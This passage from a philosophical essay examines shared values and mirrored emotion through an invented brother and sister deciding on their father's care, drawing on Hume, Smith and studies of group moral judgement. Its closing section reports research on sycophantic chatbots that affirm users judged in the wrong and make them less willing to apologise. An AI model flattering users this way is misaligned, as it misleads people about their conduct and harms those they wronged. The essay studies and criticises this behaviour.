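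People can also hold one another to account for how they deliberate. In one of Neblo's examples, a member of a group discussing something unrelated to gender becomes indignant because one of the men keeps talking over the women. Her indignation is a sign that the group should stop and discuss his behavior. If Tom keeps describing Mara's nursing as "helping out", her annoyance may lead them to a question neither had meant to discuss, about what sons and daughters owe.

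### Whether groups judge differently because they feel less

The uncle might still say that people reach better answers when they feel less. Some experiments bear on whether discussion changes people's moral judgements by calming them. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) describes how small groups judged moral dilemmas. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), includes a manuscript of the paper as a chapter and gives the details.

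In the first experiment, 73 people came to a laboratory in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. Each of them read 16 scenarios in which someone breaks a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants rated each decision from 1, "not acceptable at all", to 7, "totally acceptable". The groups then discussed eight of the scenarios for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private.

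The groups' ratings were more utilitarian, meaning more accepting of breaking the norm for the greater benefit. The average rating for the scenarios they discussed rose from about 4.0 beforehand to 4.25 in the groups, a small but statistically clear difference. In the last round, people returned to roughly their original ratings, whether or not they had discussed the scenario.

Keshmirian and her co-authors had considered two other explanations. If people wanted to look principled in front of others, the groups should have been less willing to break norms. If the arguments had persuaded people, they should have kept their new opinions afterwards. The researchers concluded instead that being with others makes it less distressing to approve of breaking a norm, and that the distress returns when people are alone.

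They tested this in a second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups who met online and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each round. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private again. Participants were less anxious after the group round than after the first private one, as the explanation predicts. But they were even less anxious after the last private round, when their distress should have returned. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, so they may have grown calmer because they were getting used to the dilemmas. Reduced stress was not among the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

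The second experiment also gives less clear evidence that the shift was temporary, because the final private ratings did not differ significantly from either the group ratings or the first private ratings.

Later work suggests that reduced emotion is not why groups are more willing to break a norm for the greater good. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a computational model to separate three possible causes, and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no less averse to taking action. If being in a group reduced people's horror at breaking norms, we would expect the norms to matter less to them. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a paper mainly about AI systems, also attribute the shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to outcomes. Emotion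 could still be involved, since a discussion might make people feel more for the five who would otherwise die.

Discussion doesn't always move people in this direction. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students in Japan whether they should pull a lever to divert a runaway train from five people towards one. When they had five seconds to answer, 52.9 per cent said yes. The share fell to 43.7 per cent with unlimited time, and to 37.0 per cent after about five minutes' discussion in groups of three or four. They also became more reluctant to be responsible for the one person's death.

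These students each answered for themselves after the discussion, whereas the German groups had to agree on a verdict about someone else's decision. People may find it easier to accept a terrible trade-off when they share responsibility for the verdict and none of them has to act. Culture may matter too, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest. But the students had begun to change their minds before they talked to anyone, so it's hard to say how much the discussion added.

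None of these results shows whether feeling distorts group judgement, because we would first need to know which answers were right. A group that feels less distress at the journalist's silence may be missing a real injustice, or it may be judging more clearly because the distress was only squeamishness. The first experiment is more useful to Mara and Tom, because it found that people agreed to verdicts that they no longer gave once they were alone. The German researchers recognise that these verdicts may have been compromises. A brother and sister who want an answer that each can regard as "ours" should probably spend a night apart thinking it over before they sign anything.

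### Moral case deliberation in hospitals

In some hospitals, health workers reason about moral questions together through moral case deliberation, an established practice in the Netherlands. A trained facilitator leads them through a real case that one of them was involved in. *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument* (de Snoo-Trimp, Molewijk and colleagues, 2020) describes the main steps. The group formulates a moral question about the case, then explores the facts, norms, values and alternatives. The deliberation may end with a decision, some common ground or only a better understanding of the situation.

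Participants express emotion mainly when they name what would be bad about each option. In *Addressing harm in moral case deliberation*, a facilitator explains that the group first states the dilemma as a choice between A and B, then names the harm on both sides, which people often express emotionally. A nurse may say she can't simply stop treatment while there are still options. Mara and Tom could do this at the kitchen table. If they move their father, he may think they have abandoned him, and if they don't, he may spend another night on the bathroom floor. Each would have to say both harms aloud, including the one he or she would rather not think about.

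Other facilitators in the same study warned that people can get so caught up in a tragic case that they stop asking themselves what they think, and one said this may go on for years. Another believed that participants shouldn't shut out their emotions or make them the main focus.

According to *The Care Dialog*, almost none of the methods for discussing ethical cases in German-speaking countries make room for feelings, whereas the Dutch method of Molewijk and colleagues treats emotions as crucial. People may still bring their feelings to a discussion when the method doesn't call for them. *The significance of ethics reflection groups in mental health care* describes groups that used a fairly rationalistic method with no special emphasis on emotion. The researchers were surprised by how many participants appreciated the way the groups dealt with strong feelings.

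Participants tend to like moral case deliberation. A review, *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, summarises two of Molewijk's evaluations. In one, from a four-year project in a psychiatric hospital, participants found the sessions very useful, according to 220 questionnaires covering 50 sessions. In the other, based on 69 questionnaires and three interviews, staff said they had become better at reflecting on their work and at holding a dialogue instead of a debate.

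De Snoo-Trimp and colleagues surveyed health workers in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, 443 of them after four sessions and 247 after eight. Respondents rated the importance of 26 possible outcomes of the sessions. More than 69 per cent rated each outcome quite or very important. After taking part, 84 per cent gave one of these ratings to being better able to share difficult emotions and thoughts, but so did 87 per cent of those who answered before their first session. The survey therefore measured what health workers want from the method but not whether they get it.

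Studies of what participants get from deliberating together have mostly been positive, but they rely on participants' own reports. De Snoo-Trimp and colleagues themselves call such research underdeveloped. It doesn't show whether the groups reach better decisions, or whether attention to feelings makes any difference. Comparing these groups with ones that use one of the German methods might help.

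Papers also differ somewhat on the aim of moral case deliberation. *Tragedy in moral case deliberation* describes the main aim as a "fusion of horizons", in which people widen and join their perspectives, rather than a solution to the case. *Developing a 'moral compass tool' based on moral case deliberations* describes the more ambitious aim of reaching a shared moral perspective on which values should prevail. Colleagues could understand one another's perspectives very well and still have no shared values to reason from.

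### If the constitutive claim is true, and if it is false

Suppose first that sharing a value requires shared emotion, and that Mara and Tom share no emotion about their father's dignity. They each value it separately. The home asks whether it may put a tracking bracelet on him. Mara finds the bracelet demeaning, but Tom points out that with it, their father could walk in the garden alone. They can compare what each of them values and look for an arrangement that satisfies both. But they can't settle the matter by asking what their shared value requires, because they don't have one.

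This may be less serious than it sounds. If Scheler is right that values exist independently of anyone's feelings, then Mara and Tom still disagree about the same thing, much as two astronomers who have never met can disagree about a star. One of them may be right about the bracelet, and may convince the other. They would lack only the ability to remind each other of something they both stand for, for example by saying "we've never treated him like that".

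They could also deliberate as Xiromeriti's parliaments do, from a policy of giving weight to dignity, without sharing the value. The answer would be "ours" in the sense that it came from their policy. That seems to be enough if they only want to reach a decision about a bracelet, but perhaps not if one of them wants to know that her brother is on her side.

If the constitutive claim is false, and Mara and Tom share the value through a joint commitment or a common policy, they can still reason from it without shared emotion, though they may do so less well. They can partly make up for the lack by visiting the home separately, listing the harms on each side, sleeping on the decision, and writing down who will visit when. If Tom feels nothing, Mara can tell him what she notices. But he then depends on her, and if she gets used to the whiteboard in the corridor, neither of them will object to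 it.

Whether the constitutive claim is true also matters to anyone who wants to help Mara and Tom. If it is true, bringing them to grieve and hope together for their father is part of giving them a common value to reason from. If it is false, this is worth doing only as far as it helps them see, test and keep to a good answer. A facilitator would have reason to ask them to name the harms in either case, so the popularity of moral case deliberation is not evidence for the claim.

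## When one party's emotions only reflect the other's

As they drive home from their second visit to the care home, Mara says the plan makes her sick with guilt, and Tom says he feels the same. Suppose he feels or looks guilty only because she does, and would have been cheerful if she had been. His guilt is then a mirrored emotion, meaning one that a person feels or displays only because the other party does.

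Tom's feeling depends on Mara's, which can make this look like a perfect case of shared emotion, but hers doesn't depend on his in the same way. His father's situation also affects him only through her.

### Hume's mirrors and Smith's spectators

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another". In his example, an onlooker catches some of a rich man's pleasure in his possessions and comes to esteem him. The rich man notices the esteem and enjoys his wealth even more, which gives the onlooker more to admire, and so on until the reflections are too faint to tell apart. Hume says the rich man's pleasure in being admired is only a reflection of his own original pleasure in his possessions.

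Hume thinks that wealth also brings its own satisfaction, so the rich man isn't wrong to enjoy it. But he would be wrong to treat the onlooker's admiration as further evidence that wealth is worth having. Mara could make the same mistake. If Tom looks guilty because she does, and seeing his face makes her feel worse, they may both end up convinced that the plan is shameful, though neither has thought of anything new about it.

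Reflection can also calm people down. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith says that someone in distress longs for others to feel exactly as he does. They never quite can, because they remember that the trouble isn't theirs. So he imagines how his situation looks to them, and begins to see it a little as they do. The resulting "reflected passion" is still his own feeling, but much weaker than the one he started with. Smith adds that an acquaintance calms us more than a friend does, and a gathering of strangers more still, because we expect less sympathy from people we know less well.

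Hume's onlooker takes on the rich man's pleasure, whereas Smith's has a calmer view of his own. If Mara imagines how her guilt looks to a brother who has watched other families make the same choice, she may realise that she has been treating a hard decision as a betrayal. But if she knows that Tom feels whatever she feels, she will find only the same guilt when she imagines how he sees her.

Smith's reflected passion can correct a feeling that is too strong, but it can also weaken one that was right. If Mara and Tom were about to do something cruel, Mara's initial horror would be more fitting than the composure she found by thinking of strangers.

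### How Tom might come to mirror Mara

Tom may simply have caught Mara's feeling through emotional contagion. He gets into the car in a good mood, Mara sits in silence with her jaw set, and after ten minutes he is miserable without having thought about their father. He may have caught only gloom, which he calls guilt because she does. Smith noticed that feelings sometimes seem to pass between people before anyone knows the cause, but he thought the effect was slight. When we hear a stranger wail, we mostly want to ask what has happened to him. Smith thought an angry man is more likely to turn us against himself than against his enemies until we know what provoked him. If Smith is right, Tom could catch Mara's sadness more easily than her indignation.

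Tom could also empathise with her. He would know why she feels guilty, imagine being in her place, and feel some of what she feels. Whether this is mirrored emotion depends on what he imagines. If he imagines only her state of mind, he will take on any mistakes it contains, such as her belief that the staff never take residents outside. He may end up feeling something different if he imagines the situation she is in. Smith thought sympathy usually works this second way, which is why we blush for a rude man who isn't ashamed of himself.

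One of Smith's examples, which is close to Mara and Tom's case, is a person who has lost his reason and "laughs and sings perhaps", unaware of his misery. The anguish of those who see him can't reflect anything he feels. It comes from imagining how they would feel in his condition if they could still judge it. If Tom is distressed to see his father singing happily in another resident's stained cardigan, his distress mirrors neither his father's feelings nor Mara's. It could still be mistaken, because Smith admits that what the onlooker imagines may be impossible, and a man who no longer minds whose cardigan he wears may be better off than his son supposes.

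Flattery is a third possibility. Tom may see that Mara wants company in her guilt, and provide it. This is tempting because, Smith thinks, nothing pleases people more than finding that others feel as they do. A man who tells a joke is mortified if nobody else laughs, and people in grief find indifference even harder to forgive. But a flatterer doesn't always reflect what the other person currently feels. If Mara hoped to be talked out of her guilt, a flattering brother would cheerfully tell her that she had nothing to feel guilty about. She would still learn nothing about the plan from his reaction, because he would be responding to what she wanted to hear.

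Finally, Tom may feel nothing and want nothing from Mara, but lower his voice and look grave because that is how people behave around someone who is upset. Funeral directors do this routinely, and it is often kind, but it can hide a useful opinion. The version of Tom who never feels anything about his father's dignity may have thought hard about the plan and concluded that it is right, while Mara thinks from his expression that he is as troubled as she is. She could then learn his view by asking for it. That wouldn't work if he had merely caught her mood, because he wouldn't yet have a view to give.

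### Two tests of a mere reflection

We can test whether Tom's guilt only reflects Mara's by asking whether he would still share her feeling when the situation called for a different one. Suppose a bed comes free on a locked ward, where their father couldn't reach the garden he loves, and Mara is so tired that she feels only relief. If Tom would be relieved just because she was, his earlier guilt was probably a reflection of hers. If he would be uneasy, he is responding to something besides his sister.

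We can also ask whether his feeling persists when she is absent. Suppose Tom drops Mara at her house and drives on alone. If his guilt fades within minutes, it probably only reflected hers. This test is rougher than the other one, because a mood he caught from her might last for hours, and a genuine sorrow might disappear during a busy afternoon at work. His reaction to news that Mara hasn't heard is more informative. Suppose the home telephones him to say that his father has been looking for his own coat. If Tom is upset before he knows what his sister thinks, he isn't taking his reaction from her.

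The tests can give different results. In De Vecchi's example, someone hates a population because her own people always have. Her hatred persists when she is alone, but it wouldn't change however well that population behaved, so long as her own people went on hating them. Conversely, Tom might think about his father only when he is with Mara, yet reliably object when she gets something wrong. The test of difference matters more for deciding about the home, because Mara needs a brother whose reaction could differ from hers. Persistence matters more for whether they hold a value together, since a value has to last through weeks apart.

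Mara can't run either test just by asking Tom whether his guilt is really his. People who have caught a feeling from someone else usually experience it as their own, and a flatterer would say yes. She would learn more by asking Tom what he felt on the visit before telling him what she felt.

### Losing an independent check

We can roughly quantify what Mara loses if Tom's guilt is a copy of hers. The calculation assumes that guilt can be correct or mistaken. Realists accept this, and so do sentimentalists who think that a feeling can be unfitting even if everyone has it. Someone who thought that the plan was wrong *because* Mara and Tom both felt guilty about it couldn't use the example, since their guilt would then make the verdict true rather than be evidence for it.

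Suppose half of such plans wrong someone, and guilt is right 70 per cent of the time. Mara would then feel guilty about 70 out of 100 plans that wrong someone and 30 out of 100 harmless ones. So if we know only that she feels guilty, the chance that the plan wrongs their father is 70 per cent. Tom's guilt is just as reliable when he judges for himself. The table shows what happens when both feel guilty.

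| How Tom comes to feel guilty | Wrongful plans that make both feel guilty, out of 100 | Harmless plans that make both feel guilty, out of 100 | Chance that a plan both feel guilty about wrongs someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always judges for himself | 49 | 9 | about 84% |
| He copies Mara 80% of the time, and otherwise judges for himself | about 66 | about 26 | about 72% |
| He always copies Mara | 70 | 30 | 70% |

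If Tom judges for himself, his agreement is valuable because he would have caught many of Mara's false alarms. She feels guilty about 30 harmless plans, and he shares her guilt about only 9 of them. If he always copies her, he shares it about all 30, and she learns nothing from his guilt that she didn't already know from her own. In the middle row, Tom thinks for himself one time in five, but his agreement raises the chance by only about 2 percentage points, which is less than a fifth of the 14-point increase when he always judges for himself.

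If Mara feels guilty and Tom doesn't, however, the chance that the plan wrongs their father falls back to 50 per cent. This holds even if Tom usually copies her, because he can only differ from her when he judges for himself. But copying makes such disagreement rarer. When Mara felt guilty, Tom would fail to share her guilt about 42 per cent of the time if he always judged for himself, about 8 per cent of the time if he usually copied her, and never if he always copied her.

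If Mara doesn't know that her brother's guilt only reflects her own, she may be worse off than if she had no brother. She would treat his guilt as independent evidence and be 84 per cent confident when she should be 70. If she also counted each rebound in Hume's series as a new sign, three rebounds would take her from 70 to about 97 per cent during a single car journey.

Nobody knows how reliable guilt is, and the 70 per cent figure is invented. The 84 per cent figure is also probably too high for siblings, because their shared upbringing may lead them to make the same mistakes even if neither copies the other. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two equally reliable strangers, though it would usually still be some evidence.

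### Uptake that he could not have refused

Suppose Mara resents Tom for missing a visit, and he feels guilty. On Helm's account, his guilt responds to her call and so recognises her standing to make it. But suppose he would have felt just as guilty if he had visited and she had mixed up the days. Then it is hard to see his guilt as recognising anything, because he hasn't considered whether her complaint is fair.

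Smith thought that approving of another person's feeling means finding that it matches what we feel when we imagine ourselves in their situation. This comparison is useful only if the two feelings might differ. If Tom's feelings always follow Mara's, he will find her resentment appropriate whatever she resents, and his approval will be worth no more to her than her own.

Tom need only be someone who would have refused if Mara's complaint had been unfair; he needn't be able to refuse whenever he likes. If he did miss the visit, and he is a decent man, he may be quite unable to shrug it off. McGeer points out that people often answer resentment with indignation. If Tom sometimes does this, Mara has reason to take his guilt seriously when he doesn't.

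Flattery causes a similar problem for gratitude. If Tom thanks Mara for persuading the staff to let their father shave himself, she may be pleased. She would be less pleased to learn that he would have thanked her just as warmly for persuading them to shave him, if she had seemed proud of that.

Mara doesn't need Tom to feel exactly as she does, either. Smith thought that the feelings of a sufferer and a spectator can never be identical ("unisons") but can be in harmony ("concords"), and that society needs nothing more. If Tom thinks his sister is a little hard on him but sees why she is hurt, he gives her a better answer than if his guilt merely mirrored her anger.

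### A value with only one holder

If Tom's emotions only reflect Mara's, she may be the only one who holds the value. His guilt has the wrong focus, in Helm's sense, because it is about Mara, just as her pleasure when he found the motorbike part was about him. When their father is humiliated, Tom is upset because Mara is, and if she stopped caring, he would have nothing to be upset about.

Someone who rejects the constitutive claim can agree with this. Tom gives weight to his father's dignity only because Mara does, so Bratman could agree if he required people to give a consideration weight for its own sake. Gilbert would still count Tom as sharing the value if Tom and Mara were jointly committed to it.

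Suppose Mara dies first. If she and Tom held the value together, he will still insist that the carers knock before they enter. If he only reflected her, he may keep insisting for a while in her memory, but he will eventually stop. Or suppose she is worn out after a year of visits and no longer minds that her father spends all day in front of a television. Tom could remind her that they used to mind if he held the value himself, but if he only reflected her, he would stop minding as well.

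Some mirroring leaves Mara without a second party only temporarily. Smith mentions that when we have read a book too often to enjoy it, we can enjoy it again by reading it to a friend, because we enter into his surprise. Similarly, Tom may have grown used to the home and feel something about it again only because Mara is shocked. At first he only reflects her shock, but it may remind him of something he used to see for himself.

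### Learning what to feel from other people

An obvious objection is that everyone learns what to feel from other people. Hume remarks elsewhere in the *Treatise* that children adopt every opinion they are offered, and that even people with excellent judgement find it hard to go against their friends' inclinations and follow their own. If Tom's guilt is a mere reflection because it came from his sister, then Mara's seems to be one too, because it came from their mother.

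Helm's work strengthens the objection. He argues that a loving caregiver can give a child access to reasons for being neat, or for being moral, that would otherwise be unconnected to anything the child already cared about. He also rejects the view that people are most autonomous on their own and that the influence of others tends to undermine their autonomy. So it would be odd for someone who accepts his account of shared values to treat Tom's dependence on Mara as a defect.

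A feeling can come from someone else without still depending on what that person feels. A three-year-old may be ashamed of getting mud on the carpet only because her father is frowning, and if he laughed, she would laugh too. At ten, she is ashamed of it even when he is out, and she tells him off when he comes in from the garden in his boots. She learned the shame from him, but it no longer depends on what he feels, just as she learned grammar from her parents and can now use it to correct them.

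The same reply applies to Tom. It doesn't matter whether he learned his guilt from his mother, or even from Mara last month, as long as he would still feel it now if Mara's mood changed but their father's situation didn't. The tests check only whether his feelings depend on Mara, who is relying on him for a second view, and not whether they depend on anyone else.

Children stop mirroring their parents gradually, and some adults mirror a parent or spouse all their lives, so there will be many borderline cases. A child who is still mirroring her father doesn't yet hold his values herself, though mirroring him may be how she comes to hold them. This counts in favour of mirroring as part of moral education, but it doesn't help two adults who have to make a decision soon.

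### Using a mirror to think

Someone who only mirrors another person's emotions can still help that person think. If Tom repeats "So you feel you'd be abandoning him", in a voice as heavy as hers, Mara may hear that "abandoning" is too strong a word. She might never have noticed this while the thought was only in her head. According to an essay excerpted in *Wisdom in the News*, friendships that fall short of the ideal can still help people learn about themselves and become better. The essay allows that chatbots are sometimes useful in similar ways.

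This is true, but in such cases Mara does the thinking herself, as she would with a diary. She may reach a better answer than she would have without Tom, but she won't have reached it *with* him, and he can't hold it as his too. Unlike a diary, Tom can also be mistaken for a second opinion. Mara loses very little if she knows that he is only reflecting her and wants that, but the losses are serious if she believes that two people have considered the plan.

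### AI systems as partners

Suppose Tom won't talk about the move, so Mara talks to a chatbot, which responds to her guilt with sympathy. Philosophers who write about such systems have mostly asked whether one could be a friend, a slightly different question from whether one could deliberate with us. But Helm takes friends as his model of people who share values and deliberate together, and several of the philosophers' arguments concern the kind of response Mara is looking for.

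Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, proposes that two individuals are friends only if each cares about the other, and is therefore disposed to look after the other, for the other's sake. Neither side of a relationship between a person and a large language model, the system behind a chatbot, meets this condition. A model may comfort Mara, but it doesn't care about her, because it has no consciousness, passions or deep values. Mara can't look after the model for its own sake, because its only interests come from people's purposes or from its own function. A swimming pool similarly does well, in a sense, when it is fit for swimming, but people don't clean it for its own sake.

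Someone might object that Mara could be disposed to care whatever the model was like, since her disposition depends only on her own mind. Helton replies that we value friendship partly for its reciprocity, which requires someone who can receive care as well as someone inclined to give it. A reader of her post raised the more basic objection that a model might have desires, which would give it interests. Helton answered that desires require experiences such as pleasure and pain. She compared models to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions, though we don't think it wants anything. The comparison is a good reason not to infer desires from clever behaviour alone. But her argument depends on the assumption that models lack such experiences, and she limits it to current models.

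Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that nobody who understands what an AI agent is can be a friend *to* it, because it has no good of its own. Cars and camels can both be in good or bad condition, but a car is in good condition when it suits the people who use it, whereas a camel's own activities are directed at its health. A user might reply that she is fond of the character who talks to her, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer that the character is a tool as well. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that speaks as a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made it talk happily about the beauty of life, Lamentbot would be broken rather than cured, because it would no longer serve the therapists' purpose.

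Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, defend the opposite view. They think feelings matter to friendship only as a sign of caring intentions and behaviour. In one of their examples, Charlie has two friends, the emotional Shelly and the undemonstrative Sam. When someone close to Charlie dies, Shelly may be too distraught to help, while Sam turns up and helps. They also describe depersonalisation disorder, which can leave people unable to feel love. One person who had recovered from it recalled knowing "academically" that they loved their family. Weijers and Munn find it implausible that such people have no friends. They argue that friendship requires only that both parties wish each other well and that their interactions are mostly rewarding. They claim that some chatbots already meet both conditions, since developers have programmed them to benefit their users, and users' approval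 works as a reward.

The argument from depersonalisation is strong, for much the same reason that it was hard to deny Ruth still valued the refugee shelter when she felt nothing about it. It is less clear that a high rating is rewarding *for* a chatbot. Lott and Hasselberger could say that a high rating is good for the chatbot only in the way that an oil change is good for a car.

The dispute about feeling is partly irrelevant to Mara's purposes, though. A brother who mirrored her perfectly could meet Weijers and Munn's conditions, since he might wish her well and they might both enjoy their talks. He could also meet Helton's, if he really loved her. But he would be useless as a check on her judgement, whereas something with no feelings and no good of its own, such as a smoke alarm, can be an excellent check. Mara needs to know whether the chatbot would depart from her feelings if her father's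 situation called for a different response.

Weijers and Munn suggest that a chatbot could use signs of a user's enjoyment to become a better conversational partner. This gives some reason to worry, because someone might learn to flatter in the same way. But they also imagine a parenting robot that works towards what is good for a child and doesn't merely do what the child says. Such a robot wouldn't just reflect the child, whether or not it felt anything.

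Chatbots also do not always agree with their users. The forum post *human ai relationality is already here* describes people who valued a model's refusals because the model was right. If a chatbot tells Mara that her plan to deceive her father is bad and gives a good reason, she can assess that reason.

The arguments about care and interests matter more for uptake and for whether anyone else holds the value. If Helton is right about what models lack, a chatbot that apologises to Mara isn't recognising her standing to complain, and one that agrees about her father's dignity doesn't give her someone who shares that value. Lott and Hasselberger add that a partner with no good of its own can't demand patience, forgiveness or sacrifice from her, as Tom does almost daily. They quote the writer Samantha Rose Hill, who says that AI companions let lonely people "fixate on a reflected image of themselves".

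Is it bad for Mara to look for such a partner in a machine? Helton, in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), argues that someone who tries to be friends with a language model is using one of the most valuable human capacities on something that can't fulfil it. She thinks this is bad in itself, even if relief from loneliness makes the relationship worthwhile overall. She compares it to pseudo-science, which defeats a sincere inquirer's attempt to learn even if the inquirer enjoys it and reasons well elsewhere. The argument doesn't apply to people who use a model for something else, such as practising their social skills.

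One reader objected that there is nothing wrong with tying your own legs together if you want to, even though it stops you walking. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot can't care about her, but talks to it as if it were a friend because this makes her less lonely, seems to be getting what she wants. Helton does include some people like this, because they may keep *experiencing* the relationship as one of mutual care while knowing that it isn't. The objection seems right about a person who wants only comfort, but it is weaker if part of her still wants a friend. Likewise, if Mara uses the chatbot to put her thoughts in order, her aim isn't frustrated, but if she wants someone to decide with, she will fail however helpful its answers are.

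### Does a language model reflect only its user?

A defender of chatbots can reply that a language model learned from the writing of a great many people, so it doesn't only mirror Mara. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) develops a version of this idea. Smith thought that we should judge our conduct as an impartial spectator would, and that we imagine this spectator based on the attitudes around us. Tomczak points out that each person's experience is narrow, so the spectator they imagine may share the biases of their society. A system that had learned from a much more varied population could supplement this spectator.

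This idea is attractive for two siblings who had the same upbringing. Mara might learn from a model that in some families nobody sees a care home as a betrayal, while in others nobody would consider one. But Tomczak also warns that such a system might reflect the user's starting assumptions or amplify the errors of the society that produced it.

Another difficulty is that developers commonly train conversational systems on people's ratings of answers. According to *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give AI systems something like emotions, such a system learns which comforting phrases people rate highly, but not whether the comfort helped. The survey adds that training on average preferences produces much the same helpful manner everywhere, and can lock in the emotional norms of the time and place in which people gave the ratings. So even if a model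 learned from many people, Mara may hear something closer to an average of their views than to the range of views that would correct her own.

The distinction that answered the objection about children also counts against this reply. Learning from millions of people explains where a model's responses came from, but doesn't show what they depend on now. A librarian with a hundred thousand books may still bring each reader only the ones that agree with that reader. If Mara types that she feels guilty and the model finds the plan troubling, she should ask whether it would have found the same plan troubling had she typed that she felt relieved. Only experiments can establish how often actual models would change their answer.

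Even a model that passed this test would be only one source. If Mara and Tom each consult it and then agree, their agreement may rest on one piece of evidence instead of two.

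## Studies of listeners and chatbots that mirror

Mara might wonder how much it matters in practice if a partner only reflects her. Researchers can't easily give people a brother like Tom, but they have told listeners to sympathise without giving an opinion, and instructed chatbots to take the user's side. Neither mirrors a person perfectly, because a sympathetic listener may respond to someone's feelings without copying them, and a chatbot that always approves of what people did will approve even when they feel terrible about it.

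### Listeners who comfort and listeners who reframe

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) tested the common belief that talking about an upsetting experience makes it less upsetting. In the study, 89 psychology students each brought someone close to them, usually a friend or partner, to the laboratory. The guest watched a short film alone, with scenes about child prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps. The student, who hadn't seen the film, then talked to the guest about it for five to ten minutes.

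While the guests watched, the researchers told some of the students to be warm and sympathetic and others to be emotionally neutral. About half of each group also had to "reframe" the film by offering a more hopeful view of it. They could point out, for example, that the livestock markets had since closed, and that human beings also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The rest gave no opinion. Two days later, 81 of the guests came back and watched the film again.

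| How the student listened | Upset after the talk (1–10) | Upset after the second viewing (1–10) | Closeness after the talk (1–7) | Closeness two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 6.05 |
| Warm, no opinion | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 6.40 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 6.15 |
| Neutral, no opinion | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 6.00 |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Based on the published averages, guests with warm listeners felt about 0.5 standard deviations closer to their listeners, but the film also upset these guests about 0.4 standard deviations more. Neither difference was statistically significant two days later. Reframing made guests about 0.5 standard deviations less upset after the talk and 0.6 less upset after the second viewing, and had no significant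 effect on closeness.

Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues that had a similar result. After watching an upsetting film, people talked to a supportive listener, talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film, talked alone or didn't talk. Only those who talked to the challenging listener recovered better than those who didn't talk.

Warmth and reframing didn't interfere with each other in the experiment, so Tom could comfort his sister and still disagree with her. For example, he could put an arm round her and tell her that other families have made the same choice. Nils and Rimé suggest that the order may matter, because people who have just had a bad experience mostly want comfort and aren't yet ready to see it differently, but they didn't test this.

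It isn't obvious that the reframing listeners helped anyone judge better. Their guests were less upset about concentration camps, but a good deal of distress is surely a fitting response to a film like this one. The listeners also passed on new facts. A guest who learned that the markets had closed had a good reason to feel a little better, but reading this in a leaflet might have helped her just as much.

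The experiment is more informative about how people can mistake closeness for progress. Two days later, guests rated whether the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Those with warm listeners gave an average rating of 4.51 out of 7, compared with 3.96 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Yet warmth had not made them less upset or changed their view of human nature. Nils and Rimé conclude that people overestimate what such conversations achieve. However, because the researchers averaged the three answers, the guests may mainly have been reporting, correctly, that they had felt better at the time.

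The warm listeners were also more like Scheler's friend than like a Tom who feels guilty only because Mara does. They showed sympathy for someone who was upset without having to be upset themselves. If their listener gave no opinion, most of the guests lacked another view of the film, whether or not the listener caught their mood.

Friends who go over the same problems again and again come closer to mirroring each other. Psychologists call this co-rumination, which includes dwelling together on how bad the problems feel. Studies have found that it predicts better friendships but also depression and poorer emotional adjustment. This resembles the result with the warm listeners, but it is weaker evidence about causes, since unhappy people may have more problems to talk about. Depression also doesn't show that the friends have misjudged anything. Two sisters who talk every night about their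 father's decline may make themselves miserable and still judge his condition correctly.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broad form of sycophancy that includes affirming the user's actions or self-image, not just agreeing with their claims. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's claim but still flatters them.

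The researchers first tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

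Three experiments then tested whether such replies affect people. The table shows how those who received a sycophantic reply differed from those who received a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI system | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
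| Real conflict from the participant's life, in a live chat of eight turns | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic reply. These messages are stronger evidence than a rating, but the other person was imaginary, so apologising had no real consequences.

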